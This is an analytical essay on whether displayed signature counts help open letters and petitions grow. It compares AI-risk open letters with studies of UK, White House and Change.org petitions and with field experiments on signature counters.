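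Comments on Raemon's post suggest other obstacles. One commenter did not want to promise to attend on an unknown date, because most days would be impossible even with 30 days' notice. Another would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000, an unusually explicit threshold. Someone else proposed starting with a target of 10,000, but Raemon replied that a march of that size would take a similar amount of work to organise. One early supporter had entered a name and email address twice, so the displayed total may include some duplicates.

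Visitors may also see 1,056 pledges against a target of 100,000 as a sign of failure. Even if every signer counted on the Statement on Superintelligence's page in July 2026 had pledged, the total would still have been nearly 29,000 short of the target.

Two public declarations from 2026 give less prominence to the number of supporters. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with the logos of supporting organisations rather than a signature total. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* has no signature total beside its form, but it advertises the "300M+ subscribers" of the online creators who lead the campaign.

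### Do these totals grow by thresholds?

The July statement's growth looks much like the attention-decay curve. The statement gained 90 signers between the counts of 28 and 29 July and another 49 by 30 July. If those counts were a day apart, each day's new signatures were about 54% of the previous day's. Continuing that decline gives 1,322 signers on 2 August and a final total of about 1,332, close to the reported 1,324 and 1,337. The decay time T is about 1.6 days, compared with 14 days in the first fit for the Statement on Superintelligence. Interest may have faded faster because AI company employees heard about the statement almost at once.

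The close fit doesn't prove that the displayed number had no effect, and the exact hours of the counts are uncertain. But there is no sign of a cascade. Between launch day and 2 August, 190 more people signed, fewer than 1% of the roughly 25,000 employees at the three largest companies who had not yet signed. If many of them had been waiting for a thousand colleagues to sign first, far more should have joined.

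At OpenAI in 2023, people who had not yet signed joined at a much higher rate. Of the 265 employees missing from the early count, about 145 (55%) had signed by 11:45 a.m. About 84 of the remaining 120 (70%) signed by 5:10 p.m., and 13 of the last 36 (36%) signed by the end of the day. The rise from 55% to 70% is consistent with growing support drawing people in, and the later fall could mean that those left were firmly opposed or hard to reach.

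The rise could also have happened only because the second interval was longer. It lasted almost five and a half hours if the 11:45 update was in Eastern time, or under two and a half if it was in Pacific time. Employees who already supported Altman may have woken up, read the news and signed without being influenced by earlier signatures.

The OpenAI letter is still a better candidate for threshold behaviour than the three main letters, mainly because each employee's reasons to sign depended on how many others signed. If the company kept the document's edit history, researchers could check whether people tended to sign soon after their own teammates. They would need to allow for teammates who had talked beforehand and might have signed together without looking at the list.

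## What thousands of online petitions show about growth

Government petition sites provide far more evidence about growth than a few AI letters can. Thousands of petitions on the same site use the same page design and rules, and each displays a public signature count, so researchers can see how signatures normally grow and what happens to that growth near an official target.

Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates*, recorded the signature total of every open petition on the British prime minister's Downing Street website once a day from February 2009 until the site closed in March 2011. Yasseri and colleagues used a program to record hourly totals for petitions on the site that replaced it and on the White House site We the People. Chan and colleagues had the most detailed data, with the exact time of each of 24.5 million signatures on White House petitions.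 Vidgen and Yasseri (2019), in *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government*, had only final totals, but for a later period, 2015 to 2017.

| Study | Petitions | Timing | Official target | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and colleagues | 8,326 | Daily | 500 | 6% |
| Yasseri and colleagues, UK site | About 20,000 | Hourly | 10,000 for a response, 100,000 for a possible debate | Under 1%, 0.1% |
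| Vidgen and Yasseri | 10,950 | Final totals | 10,000 and 100,000 | 4.4%, 0.6% |
| Chan and colleagues | 3,682 | Every signature | 100,000 (25,000 until January 2013) | 1.6% |

The last two rows overstate how well petitions do. The White House data leave out every petition that failed to get 150 signatures in its first 30 days, and the UK site rejected nearly two-thirds of the petitions submitted between 2015 and 2017.

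### Most petitions stop almost at once

Half of the UK petitions that Yasseri and colleagues followed never got a second signature. The few that gained many signatures mostly did so quickly. On the Downing Street site, 534 petitions reached 500 signatures, 230 of them on the day they opened. The median time to reach 500 was two days, and only 31 petitions took more than 30 days, although petitions normally stayed open for a year.

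The pattern was similar on the next site, despite its larger target. Government Digital Service's *e petitions the first 100 days* (2011) reports that most of the petitions that had reached the target of 100,000 signatures did so within a week, although they had 12 months. The post links this fast growth to media coverage and prominent promotion.

Growth also came in bursts. Hale and colleagues found that most day-to-day changes in a petition's signing were tiny and a few were enormous. Kurtosis, which measures how much a distribution consists of such extremes, is 3 or 0 for a bell curve, depending on the convention, and was 1,445 for the petitions. Successful petitions alone showed a similar pattern, so it wasn't just due to tiny petitions jumping from two signatures to ten. People waiting for others to sign first would produce bursts, but so would a newspaper article or a mailing to a large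 charity's members. Hale and colleagues accept that the pattern cannot show a causal effect.

Better writing doesn't seem to help a little-known petition attract signatures. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions from Change.org, which had added an AI tool that drafts petitions. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before people in Australia, which allowed a comparison. The tool made the typical petition about 54 words longer, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to it better written and more persuasive. But access didn't make petitions more likely to reach 10 signatures, which only 39% did during the main analysis period. This evidence is about how petitions gain their first signatures, and it may not apply to a letter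 that already has press attention.

A petition that starts slowly can still take off later. The most popular UK petition of 2015 to 2017, with 4.15 million signatures, asked for rules that would trigger a second referendum on leaving the European Union. Its creator posted it on 23 May 2016, a month before the referendum, but the surge in signatures came only afterwards, in response to the result. Vidgen and Yasseri had no daily counts and dated all of a petition's signatures to the day it was created, so their graphs show the surge before the referendum.

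### A model in which outreach fades

Yasseri and colleagues describe the usual pattern, a fast start followed by a sharp slowdown, with a model in which every signature brings in more signatures:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ r(t)).

N(t) is the petition's total signatures after t hours, and μ represents that individual petition's appeal. The outreach factor r(t) is the same for every petition on the site and falls as a petition gets older. A petition with 100 signatures, a μ of 2 and an outreach factor of 0.1 would gain 100 × 2 × 0.1, or 20 signatures, in the next hour.

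In this invented example, the outreach factor starts at 1 and halves every hour. Each petition starts with only its creator's signature.

| Hour | Outreach factor | Total if μ = 4 | Total if μ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 30 | 135 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 45 | 270 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 56 | 405 |
| 6 | 0.03125 | 63 | 506 |
| Eventually | Near 0 | 72 | 644 |

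Doubling a petition's appeal multiplies its final total by nine, because the advantage compounds every hour. This helps explain why a few petitions on a site can get hundreds of thousands of signatures while thousands get almost none, even if they differ only moderately in appeal.

To estimate the outreach factor from real petitions, the researchers used logarithms, which turn the hourly multiplications into a sum. When growth in each hour is small, the model becomes approximately

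log N(t) = μ × (r(0) + r(1) + … + r(t − 1)).

The average of log N(t) over all petitions therefore rises each hour by an amount proportional to that hour's outreach. Writing E for the average over all petitions, they calculated

r(t) = (E[log N(t)] − E[log N(t − 1)]) / E[log N(t)].

Hourly growth fell to 0.1% after 10 hours on the UK site and 30 hours on the White House site. The researchers concluded that a petition's fate is nearly settled after a day or two. But the 0.1% is a share of the natural logarithm of the signature count, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 signatures. Although signing has slowed a great deal by then, a petition of that size would still be gaining about seven signatures an hour.

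The model fitted the average growth curve much better than two S-shaped curves did, including one with more adjustable parameters. This is evidence that petitions don't normally go through a long, quiet build-up to a tipping point. It is weaker evidence about unusual petitions, because an average can hide them. In *Temporal dynamics and success patterns of online petitions*, Kovacs, Buryakov and colleagues (2025) compared the growth curves of all admitted petitions on Taiwan's JOIN site, where the target is 5,000 signatures in 60 days. They sorted the curves into three groups by shape, using a method that can match similar curves even if one runs faster than the other. They had to choose the number of groups, so three is partly their decision. They also stress that the timing of signatures varies greatly.

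A good fit also doesn't show that signatures bring in more signatures. In the example with μ = 4, the petition gains 4, 10, 15, 15, 11 and 7 signatures in its first six hours. A charity's email to its members could produce the same numbers without any signer telling anyone else, if a few members opened it at once, more opened it over lunch, and the rest ignored it. The formula would still fit, but μ and r(t) would describe when people read their email.

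Signatures may bring in others through shared links, but the sharing is often brief. In *Mapping the e-petition ecosystem through Social Media*, Santagiustina and Ramaciotti (2026) studied 164,370 posts on X that linked to petition sites between February 2023 and November 2024. They found that most people's involvement was brief and limited to a particular issue. Among petitions whose links appeared at least twice, only a little over 20% were still circulating after three weeks or more. The data don't include signatures, but if links stopped circulating, signing would slow, regardless of the total displayed on the page.

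### Separating shared links from mass broadcasts

Chan and colleagues tried to work out from signature times alone whether people had heard of a petition from one another or from a single large source, such as a news programme. They reasoned that a broadcast should produce a sharp peak in signatures, while a link passed from person to person should produce a smoother rise and fall.

They measure this with the exceed ratio. For every day with more signatures than both the day before and the day after, they subtract the higher of the two neighbouring days' counts from that day's count. They then add up these differences and divide by the petition's total signatures.

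| Petition | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Exceed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 | (400 − 100)/650 = 0.46 |
| Smooth peak | 100 | 250 | 200 | 100 | (250 − 200)/650 = 0.08 |

The ratio averaged 0.152 for the 59 White House petitions that reached the official target and 0.224 for the others. Chan and colleagues infer that successful petitions depended less on broadcasts and more on person-to-person sharing.

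This inference is shaky. A video that people watch over a week is a broadcast but would leave a smooth curve, while a link in a busy group chat could leave a sharp peak. A petition that averages five signatures a day will also have jagged daily counts by chance, even if interest is steady, while one that averages thousands won't. Small petitions would therefore tend to have higher exceed ratios even if people heard about all petitions in the same way.

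Their other test compares signatures on the first two days. Among successful petitions, 68% gained more signatures on the second day than on the first, compared with 38% of unsuccessful ones. They assume that organisers make their main announcement on the first day, so they take a bigger second day as a sign of the petition's own appeal. Petitions that peaked later also tended to finish larger, by about 263 signatures for each day's delay, but the timing of the peak explained only about 1% of the variation in totals.

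They then simulated 5,000 petitions, each with an audience of 10,000 people. An average of three broadcasts per petition brought in groups of signers, and each signer also passed the petition on to others, at a rate that varied between petitions. Simulated petitions that peaked later finished larger, as the real ones did. Nobody in the simulation could see a signature total, so the links between the shape of a petition's growth and its final size can arise without visible totals, though Chan and colleagues note that the real petitions may have worked differently.

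### Deadlines and official targets

Signatures on many White House petitions surged just before the 30-day deadline. Chan and colleagues also found that signing dropped suddenly on day 30 for petitions that had not reached 100,000 signatures. They cite this, along with the slowdown after 100,000 signatures, as evidence against a simple model of contagion, in which each person who hears of a petition is equally likely to sign at any time.

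The surge before the deadline is weak evidence that people were reacting to the total. Only 59 of the 3,682 petitions reached the target, so if many petitions had a surge, most of those must have fallen short. Their late signers may have been answering a final appeal from the organisers or may have put off signing until the last moment, and they could have done either without looking at the total.

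The slowdown after a target is more informative, and it appears on the British sites too. Hale and colleagues ranked the Downing Street petitions by size and found a bend in the curve at 500 signatures, the number then needed for an official response. On the later site, the bends were at the new targets of 10,000 and 100,000. Because the bends moved when the government changed the targets, a natural limit on the audience is unlikely to explain them.

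In Vidgen and Yasseri's data, signature totals closely followed a power law up to 10,000, meaning that each tenfold increase in size left about the same fraction of petitions. Of the 3,916 petitions with at least 100 signatures, 486 had at least 10,000, so about 35% remained after each tenfold step. At that rate, about 170 would have reached 100,000, but only 65 did.

Vidgen and Yasseri suggest that creators may campaign less once they have secured a response, or that potential signers may think the petition has already succeeded. Only the second explanation involves visitors looking at the total. Neither describes a threshold in Granovetter's sense, because a person who waits until 95,000 others have signed should still be willing to sign at 101,000. She would refuse only because the government had already promised what her signature was meant to help obtain.

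Some evidence suggests that the 500-signature target didn't help many petitions reach it, either. According to Yasseri and colleagues, the share of petitions that reached 500 signatures was similar on the older UK site and the newer one, where that number no longer earned anything. If people had often signed to help a petition reach 500, the share should have fallen when the target moved. The newer site also stopped listing the names of recent signers, so the comparison gives no sign that those names mattered much. But the two sites operated at different times and may have had different audiences, and an increase for one reason could have hidden a fall for another.

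### The AI letters beside the petitions

The three AI letters are most comparable to the small minority of petitions that took off, because they started with hundreds of names and with reporters ready to write about them. Most petitions start with one creator and no publicity. Of the UK petitions from 2015 to 2017, 64% got fewer than 100 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's least-signed letter has 110.

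AI risk letters also start fast. About 85% of the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement did so by the end of launch day. But the Statement on Superintelligence kept growing for much longer than the petition studies suggest. It went from 15,000 signatures on its first evening to 65,000 by the end of October 2025. Over those nine days, its outreach factor, the measure used by Yasseri and colleagues, averaged about 0.06% an hour, below the level at which they considered a petition's fate nearly settled. A letter that starts with thousands of signatures can add tens of thousands more while this measure is close to zero.

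Comparing the first two days doesn't work well for the letters. The July statement's launch-day total included people who had signed before the page was public, a group most government petitions don't have. The statement gained only about 90 signatures the next day, so the comparison would make it look like a failing petition.

The letters also had no deadline and no official target, so the bends and surges in signature counts on government petition sites are a poor guide to how the letters grew. Nothing changed for the pause letter when it passed 10,000 or 30,000 signatures, and nobody lost the chance to sign by waiting. Some sympathetic visitors may have put off signing and then forgotten.

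The petitions' dependence on launch coverage is easier to apply to the AI letters. Petitions on the government sites mostly succeeded early or not at all, and the AI letters got nearly all their press coverage at the start. If news brings people to the page, a later event could also attract new signers to a letter whose total has levelled off, as the referendum result did for the petition about a second vote.

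### Why a big first day predicts a big total

Hale and colleagues found a strong statistical link between a petition's first-day signatures and its final total. The early signatures may have persuaded later visitors to sign, but several other causes could produce the same link.

First-day signatures and final totals are linked partly because the total includes the first day's signatures. A petition that gets 500 on its first day cannot finish with 400. To find out whether a strong start led to more signing later, researchers would have to compare first-day signatures with those from the second day onwards.

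The size of the reported link is also hard to interpret. The researchers fitted an equation for the logarithm of the final total, in which each first-day signature adds 0.0004. By this equation, a petition on business that would otherwise finish with about 23 signatures would finish with about 34 if it gained 1,000 on its first day, which is impossible. The equation therefore can't be used to estimate how many later signatures an early one brings, although the link is real.

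Even without the arithmetic problem, a petition's appeal and publicity affect how many signatures it gets each day. Suppose one organiser has a mailing list of 100,000 people and another has a list of 1,000, and interest fades equally fast after both launches. The first petition will get more signatures on the first day and every later day, even if the signature counters are hidden. Under the attention-decay formula with a decay time of five days, the first day always brings in about 18% of the final total. The final total can therefore be predicted by multiplying the first-day figure by about 5.5, even though no visitor reacted to the signature count.

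The design of a petition website can also help petitions that start strongly. Visitors to the Downing Street homepage could sort petitions by number of signatures or by date, which made the largest and newest petitions easiest to find. A petition with a big first day would then get more visitors, and more signatures, because of its place in the list, even if the total didn't influence people who opened its page. The newer UK site later added a list of trending petitions, which gave researchers a chance to study this effect. The effect should be much smaller for the AI letters, because most people presumably reach them through a direct link.

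Hale and colleagues thought the first day might matter because of how news of a petition spreads online, or because early signers encourage others to sign. They proposed experiments to tell these explanations apart.

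## Experiments that changed the number people saw

Helen Margetts, one of those researchers, had already run an experiment of this kind. For *Social information and political participation on the internet* (2011), Margetts, John and colleagues asked 668 people whether they would sign each of six petitions on international issues such as whaling, cluster bombs and climate change. A control group of 173 saw no signature totals. The other 495 saw a total beside each petition, which was under 100 for two petitions, between 100 and a million for two, and over a million for two.

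The researchers randomly varied which petitions showed large totals and which showed small ones. They took the totals from real online petitions on each issue. The fair trade petition, for example, appeared with 25, 22,777 or 17,800,244 signatures.

| Total shown | Share willing to sign | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | |
| Under 100 | 60.6% | −0.9 points |
| 100 to 1 million | 63.4% | +1.9 points |
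| Over 1 million | 66.7% | +5.2 points |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. If totals had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. Margetts and colleagues suggest that totals may influence people only once they reach about a million signatures. They had chosen that boundary after a pilot with 47 people, in which showing the total made a significant difference only for the one petition with over a million signatures.

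The evidence that seeing a total affects signing is stronger than the evidence that the total must pass a threshold to do so. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent puts the effect of the middle totals between −2 and +6 points, so they could have worked as well as the largest ones. The gap between the middle and largest totals is 3.3 points, which would arise by chance about one time in eight. Among totals from 1 million to 17.8 million, larger ones didn't attract more signers.

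This uncertainty matters because the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence both belong in the middle group, where totals ranged from 1,189 to 575,000. Within that group, larger totals were associated with slightly more signing, but the pattern was not quite significant. It is also hard to interpret because each issue had only one middle total, and the largest, 575,000, was for climate change, a cause that 92% of participants already supported.

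Unlike someone who has just read about a letter in the news, participants received £6 to £8, considered all six petitions in a row, and showed they were willing to sign by entering their name and contact details. They could also donate 20p of their payment to each cause, but the totals did not significantly affect whether they did. It also made no difference whether the previous petition had shown a much larger or smaller total.

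### Added signatures on Change.org

Researchers can avoid the artificial setting by adding signatures to petitions on a working site. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and his colleagues tried this in 2014. They ran experiments that gave an early boost to some users of Kickstarter, Epinions, Wikipedia and Change.org, according to Healy (2014) in *Success breeds success up to a point*.

Researchers chose 200 recent Change.org petitions and added 12 signatures to a random half. Over the next two weeks, the boosted petitions gained an average of 2.32 signatures from other people, and the rest gained 1.74. If the added signatures had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

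van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, suspected that the earlier experiment had simply been too small. The petitions also dealt with very different subjects, and differences in their appeal could easily hide an effect of half a signature. For a new experiment they wrote 400 petitions of their own, all asking US state governments to reduce economic inequality through taxes. There were eight for each state, covering four tax proposals with either a moral or an economic argument.

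Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from a pool of 60 students and staff at Stony Brook University who supported all the petitions. Those numbers were too low to put a petition on Change.org's list of popular petitions, so a higher starting total could not bring in more visitors that way. The researchers then counted signatures from everyone else.

| Starting signatures | Average gained, all signers | Average gained, excluding people who signed several |
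|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

The right-hand column rises at every step, and its trend is statistically significant. The column for all signers dips slightly at 23, and its trend is not significant. Van de Rijt and colleagues give more weight to people who signed only one petition, because the others, one of whom signed 321 of the 400, probably didn't judge each petition separately. This is reasonable, but it leaves very little data. With 100 petitions in each row, the right-hand column represents only 241 signatures, and the gap between the top and bottom rows is 34.

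The researchers estimate that it took about 150 starting signatures to bring in one more. At that rate, the extra signature would attract only 1/150 of another on average, and all the later rounds together would add less than 1% to the total. The researchers conclude that the effect is too small to make much difference even to far more popular petitions.

That last step is doubtful, because the number of extra signatures also depends on how many people visit the page. Raising the starting count from 5 to 59 signatures increased new signatures by 72%, from an average of 0.47 to 0.81 per petition. The absolute gain was tiny because hardly anyone was signing. With the same signing rates, a page with a thousand times as many visitors would gain 340 signatures instead of 0.34.

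A 72% increase may still be a poor guide to larger totals. Fifty-nine signatures could reassure a visitor that a petition has support beyond its creator, which is already obvious for a letter with 30,000. Soong Moon Kang, who worked on the 2014 experiments, says in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that it was the initial boost that mattered. Doubling the funding the researchers gave did not double the later success. The 2016 petitions show no such levelling off, but they covered only a narrow range.

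The choice of tax affected signing about as much as the starting total did. Petitions for a tax on millionaires gained 0.37 more signatures than petitions to raise the capital gains tax, excluding people who signed several. Raising the starting total from 5 to 59 signatures added 0.34. Organisers may therefore gain as much from improving a letter's main request as from showing a higher total.

Greater visibility could also explain the 2014 result, even if nobody reacted to the number of signatures. By the time of the later experiment, a petition needed five signatures to appear on Change.org's list of recent petitions. If the same rule applied in 2014, the 12 added signatures would have put some petitions on the list, where more people could find them. The later experiment avoided this problem by starting every petition with at least five signatures.

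### A list of trending petitions

A site can also make popular petitions easier to find. In late March 2012, the homepage of the British government's petition site began listing the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. Totals were already visible throughout the site, so the change mainly affected which petitions people noticed.

Hale, John and colleagues (2018), in *How digital design shapes political participation*, treated the redesign as a natural experiment, an outside change that divides people almost as randomly as a researcher would. People who visited just before the change should have been much like those who visited just after it, so the researchers compared the two periods using hourly totals for every petition on the site.

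The list didn't increase signing overall. Between January and July 2012, the site averaged about 11,800 signatures a day before the break in the trend and 7,300 a day after it. The list probably didn't cause the decline, because the site was losing its novelty and people were creating fewer petitions. The best-fitting date for the break was 26 March, but a copy of the homepage from 27 March doesn't show the list. The decline could also have hidden a small increase caused by the list.

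Signatures became more concentrated after the change. Hale and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every petition gets the same number of signatures and close to 1 if one petition gets nearly all of them. The weekly average rose from 0.85 in the three months before the change to 0.92 in the three months after. The number of petitions with more than 100,000 signatures rose from 3 to 14, though the data cover a longer period after the change than before it.

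They then compared neighbouring petitions on the list. Because the petition in first place was already growing faster than the one in second, they subtracted each petition's average hourly growth over the previous 18 hours. After this adjustment, the petition in first place still gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour than the one in second, and the petition in third gained up to two more than the one in fourth. The other neighbouring places showed no clear difference, even sixth and seventh, although visitors had to click to see petitions below sixth. Part of the advantage could still come from news that had broken within the hour, since it would both lift a petition to the top and keep it growing.

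The list probably doesn't account for all of the extra concentration. Hale and colleagues estimated that about 40% of active visits to the site passed through the homepage. If all those visitors had signed a leading petition because of the list, the Gini coefficient would have risen by about (1 − 0.85) × 0.40, or 0.06. It actually rose by 0.07. Hale and colleagues consider the two figures consistent, but it is unlikely that every visitor followed the list. Petitions stayed open for a year and the site was less than a year old, so old petitions with few new signatures were accumulating, which would also raise the coefficient.

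The redistribution itself is plausible, because some people evidently came to the site without a particular petition in mind. Hale and colleagues call them "aimless petitioners". Many had typed in the site's address or searched for it on Google, and they could find a petition to sign in the list at the top of the page.

When a cause has several rival petitions, a trending list might change which one gets the most signatures without adding supporters. Suppose that 100 aimless petitioners each sign one of two petitions on AI, 50 for each. If a trending list moves 30 of them from one to the other, the totals become 80 and 20, but the cause still has 100 signatures. That could help the cause if the government responds only to petitions above a certain size. Otherwise, the smaller petition loses 30 signatures with no benefit to the cause.

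When a cause has only one letter, that letter can't take signatures from a rival petition. The nearest equivalent to the trending list is the card that the Future of Life Institute places beneath its older letters to advertise the superintelligence statement. The card could send more people to the statement, and they could still sign the older letter by filling in a separate form.

### Counters with five- and six-figure totals

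The tests closest to the AI letters come from NextAfter, a fundraising consultancy, which helped two American conservative groups compare versions of their sign-up pages. *How social proof improved the statement of belief's email registration rate* compared a pledge for the legal group Alliance Defending Freedom that invited people to "join with us" with a version that gave the number who had already signed, nearly 20,000. *How a single social proof indicator affects name conversion* compared the same anti-abortion declaration with and without a counter showing nearly 200,000 names.

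| Total shown | Visitors | Signed without number | Signed with number | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 20,000 | 47,250 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Nearly 200,000 | 8,811 | 57.2% | 62.0% | 8.4% |

These results suggest that showing a total well below a million can attract signers. If equal numbers of visitors saw each version, the true increase could plausibly be from 1% to 18% for the pledge and from 5% to 12% for the declaration. Both ranges are compatible with the 2011 experiment, where the measured relative increase for the middle totals was 3% but the true increase could have been as much as 10%.

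NextAfter sells such tests and so has a reason to publish the successful ones, which means the typical effect may be smaller. One of its own tests found the opposite effect. In *How removing branding and social proof to simplify a petition*, sign-ups rose by 2.8% when the logo and a message about the size of the group's community were removed from a petition page. Donations on the following page fell sharply, and NextAfter ended the test. Because the logo and the message were removed together, either could have caused both changes.

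An academic experiment on smaller totals also had mixed results. Porten-Cheé, Kunst and colleagues showed about 4,100 people in Australia and Germany a petition with either 9 or 1,084 signatures (*The effects of narratives and popularity cues on signing online petitions*, 2021). The larger total made people more willing to sign a petition asking a supermarket chain to use carbon-neutral suppliers, but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign one for higher welfare spending. The researchers suggest that totals matter more on issues people find highly relevant, but two petitions are too few to establish this.

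Many participants hadn't taken in the number, even though the researchers had told them to read carefully because they would be asked questions. They were asked how many people had signed, on a scale from 1 (fewer than 10) to 7 (more than 1,000). Those who had seen 9 signatures should have answered 1, but their average answer for the climate petition was 3.3. People reading an AI letter don't expect questions, so they may notice the counter even less.

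### Percentages, low numbers and targets

Open letters can't easily use percentages. Margetts and colleagues describe a hotel experiment in which guests were 26% more likely to reuse their towels when a message told them that 75% of other guests had done so. In another experiment they cite, telling people that 64% of others had given to charity worked hardly any better than telling them 46% had. None of the AI letters can report a share near either of these, and even the July 2026 statement by AI company employees has only about 4%.

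Low totals seem to do little to discourage signing. In the 2011 experiment, showing totals under 100 lowered signing by 0.9 points, well within the range of chance. Low totals may even increase participation, since Hassell found in *Negative Descriptive Social Norms and Political Action* that hearing about other people's inaction made some people more willing to act. However, that research relied on hypothetical situations, and people who see a nearly empty petition may also doubt its quality.

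None of these experiments showed people a target, so the best evidence on targets is still the slowdown that Chan and colleagues observed after White House petitions reached 100,000 signatures. They connect it to the goal gradient, a tendency to work harder as a goal gets closer, which the psychologist Clark Hull described after watching rats run faster as they neared food in a maze. If the same applies to pledges, the March to Stop Superintelligence's target of 100,000 would help most when the total is close to it, and the total is still far below. Margetts and colleagues proposed telling people that petitions with two million signatures make a difference, which would test whether a target changes how people see a given total.

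### Famous names, careers and news coverage

The experiments lacked much of the context of an AI letter. In the 2011 study, every petition had the same plain format and the other signers were anonymous. The Change.org petitions named students and staff whom few visitors would have recognised. Visitors to the pause letter, by contrast, saw the names of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio near the top. Struckman and Kupiec credit expert signatures with giving the letter the credibility that made it famous. If the names had already persuaded visitors that the letter was serious, the signature count would have influenced them less.

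Famous names can also put people off. In *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts*, Rand and Yoeli (2024) told supporters of Joe Biden that most supporters of Donald Trump never wore masks during the pandemic, and the Biden supporters then said they would wear masks more. By analogy, a progressive who sees Steve Bannon's name on the superintelligence statement might become less willing to sign. Susan Rice's name could reassure the same person, which may be why the organisers wanted both. A total of 70,000 doesn't show which political side the signers are on, so it probably avoids this problem.

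Professional risk is an even bigger gap in the evidence. Nobody in these experiments could lose a job by signing, so they didn't test whether people feel safer signing when many others have. The only extra cost was the 20p donation in the 2011 study, which isn't comparable to a threat to someone's career. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect a much stronger effect when people see friends or acquaintances taking part. That could well apply to AI company employees, but these experiments didn't test it.

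News coverage probably weakens the effect of a counter. Someone who has just read that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" signed a letter already has a rough number in mind, even if the page shows none. An experiment that hid the counter from half the visitors would then measure only the added effect of an exact, current number. Fewer visitors in the NextAfter tests would have known the total in advance.

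Coverage and personal appeals also determine who reaches the page. Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2015), in *When Treatments are Tweets*, found that private messages to a non-profit's Twitter followers greatly increased support for a petition, while public tweets had no effect. In a field experiment by Gonzalez Vaillant, Tyagi and colleagues (2015), unpopular online campaigns sometimes revived unexpectedly when new recruits began mobilising others. Past momentum predicted growth only in the short run. A YouTube video about a letter could revive its growth in the same way, and this would easily outweigh a 10% change in the share of visitors who sign.

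### Which effects the letters' records could reveal

Based on these experiments, a reasonable guess is that showing a five-figure total raises signing by 0% to 10%. If the increase was 10% throughout, the counter would account for about 2,900 of the pause letter's 31,810 signatures and 6,500 of the 71,390 on the superintelligence statement. The Change.org estimate of one extra signature for every 150 would imply only about 200 and 500 extra signatures, but that estimate comes from petitions with very few visitors.

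An effect of either size would be undetectable in the dated totals. The unexplained fall in the superintelligence total was ten times the larger estimate, and the pause letter has no published count from April 2023, when it was growing fastest. As with any growth curve, even a doubling in the share of visitors who signed could look the same as a rise in the number of visitors.

Randomly showing the signature total to half of the visitors to the letter's page would be a far more sensitive test. The table below gives the number of visitors needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect, assuming that 5% sign when they see no total.

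| Increase in signing | Visitors needed | Signatures they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,900 | 180 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 900 |
| 10% | 62,000 | 3,300 |
| 3% | 670,000 | 34,000 |
| 1% | 6 million | 300,000 |

The superintelligence statement gained about 14,000 signatures on its first day, so its organisers could have detected a 10% effect before that evening. Detecting a 3% effect, like the one for the middle totals in the 2011 experiment, would have taken roughly the first week. The pause letter had slightly too few signatures in total to detect an effect of that size. A 1% effect would be too small to detect on any of these letters, but it would hardly matter to the organisers.

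An experiment on a smaller letter could detect only a very large effect. The extinction statement gained 314 names in the 16 months after its launch, so if the center had tested a counter on those signers, it could have detected an increase of about 40% or more. The July 2026 statement gained about 200 names after launch day, enough to detect an increase of about 50% or more. The only effect that large in these experiments was the 72% difference between starting with 5 and 59 signatures on Change.org, but all three main AI letters had hundreds of names before the public could sign.
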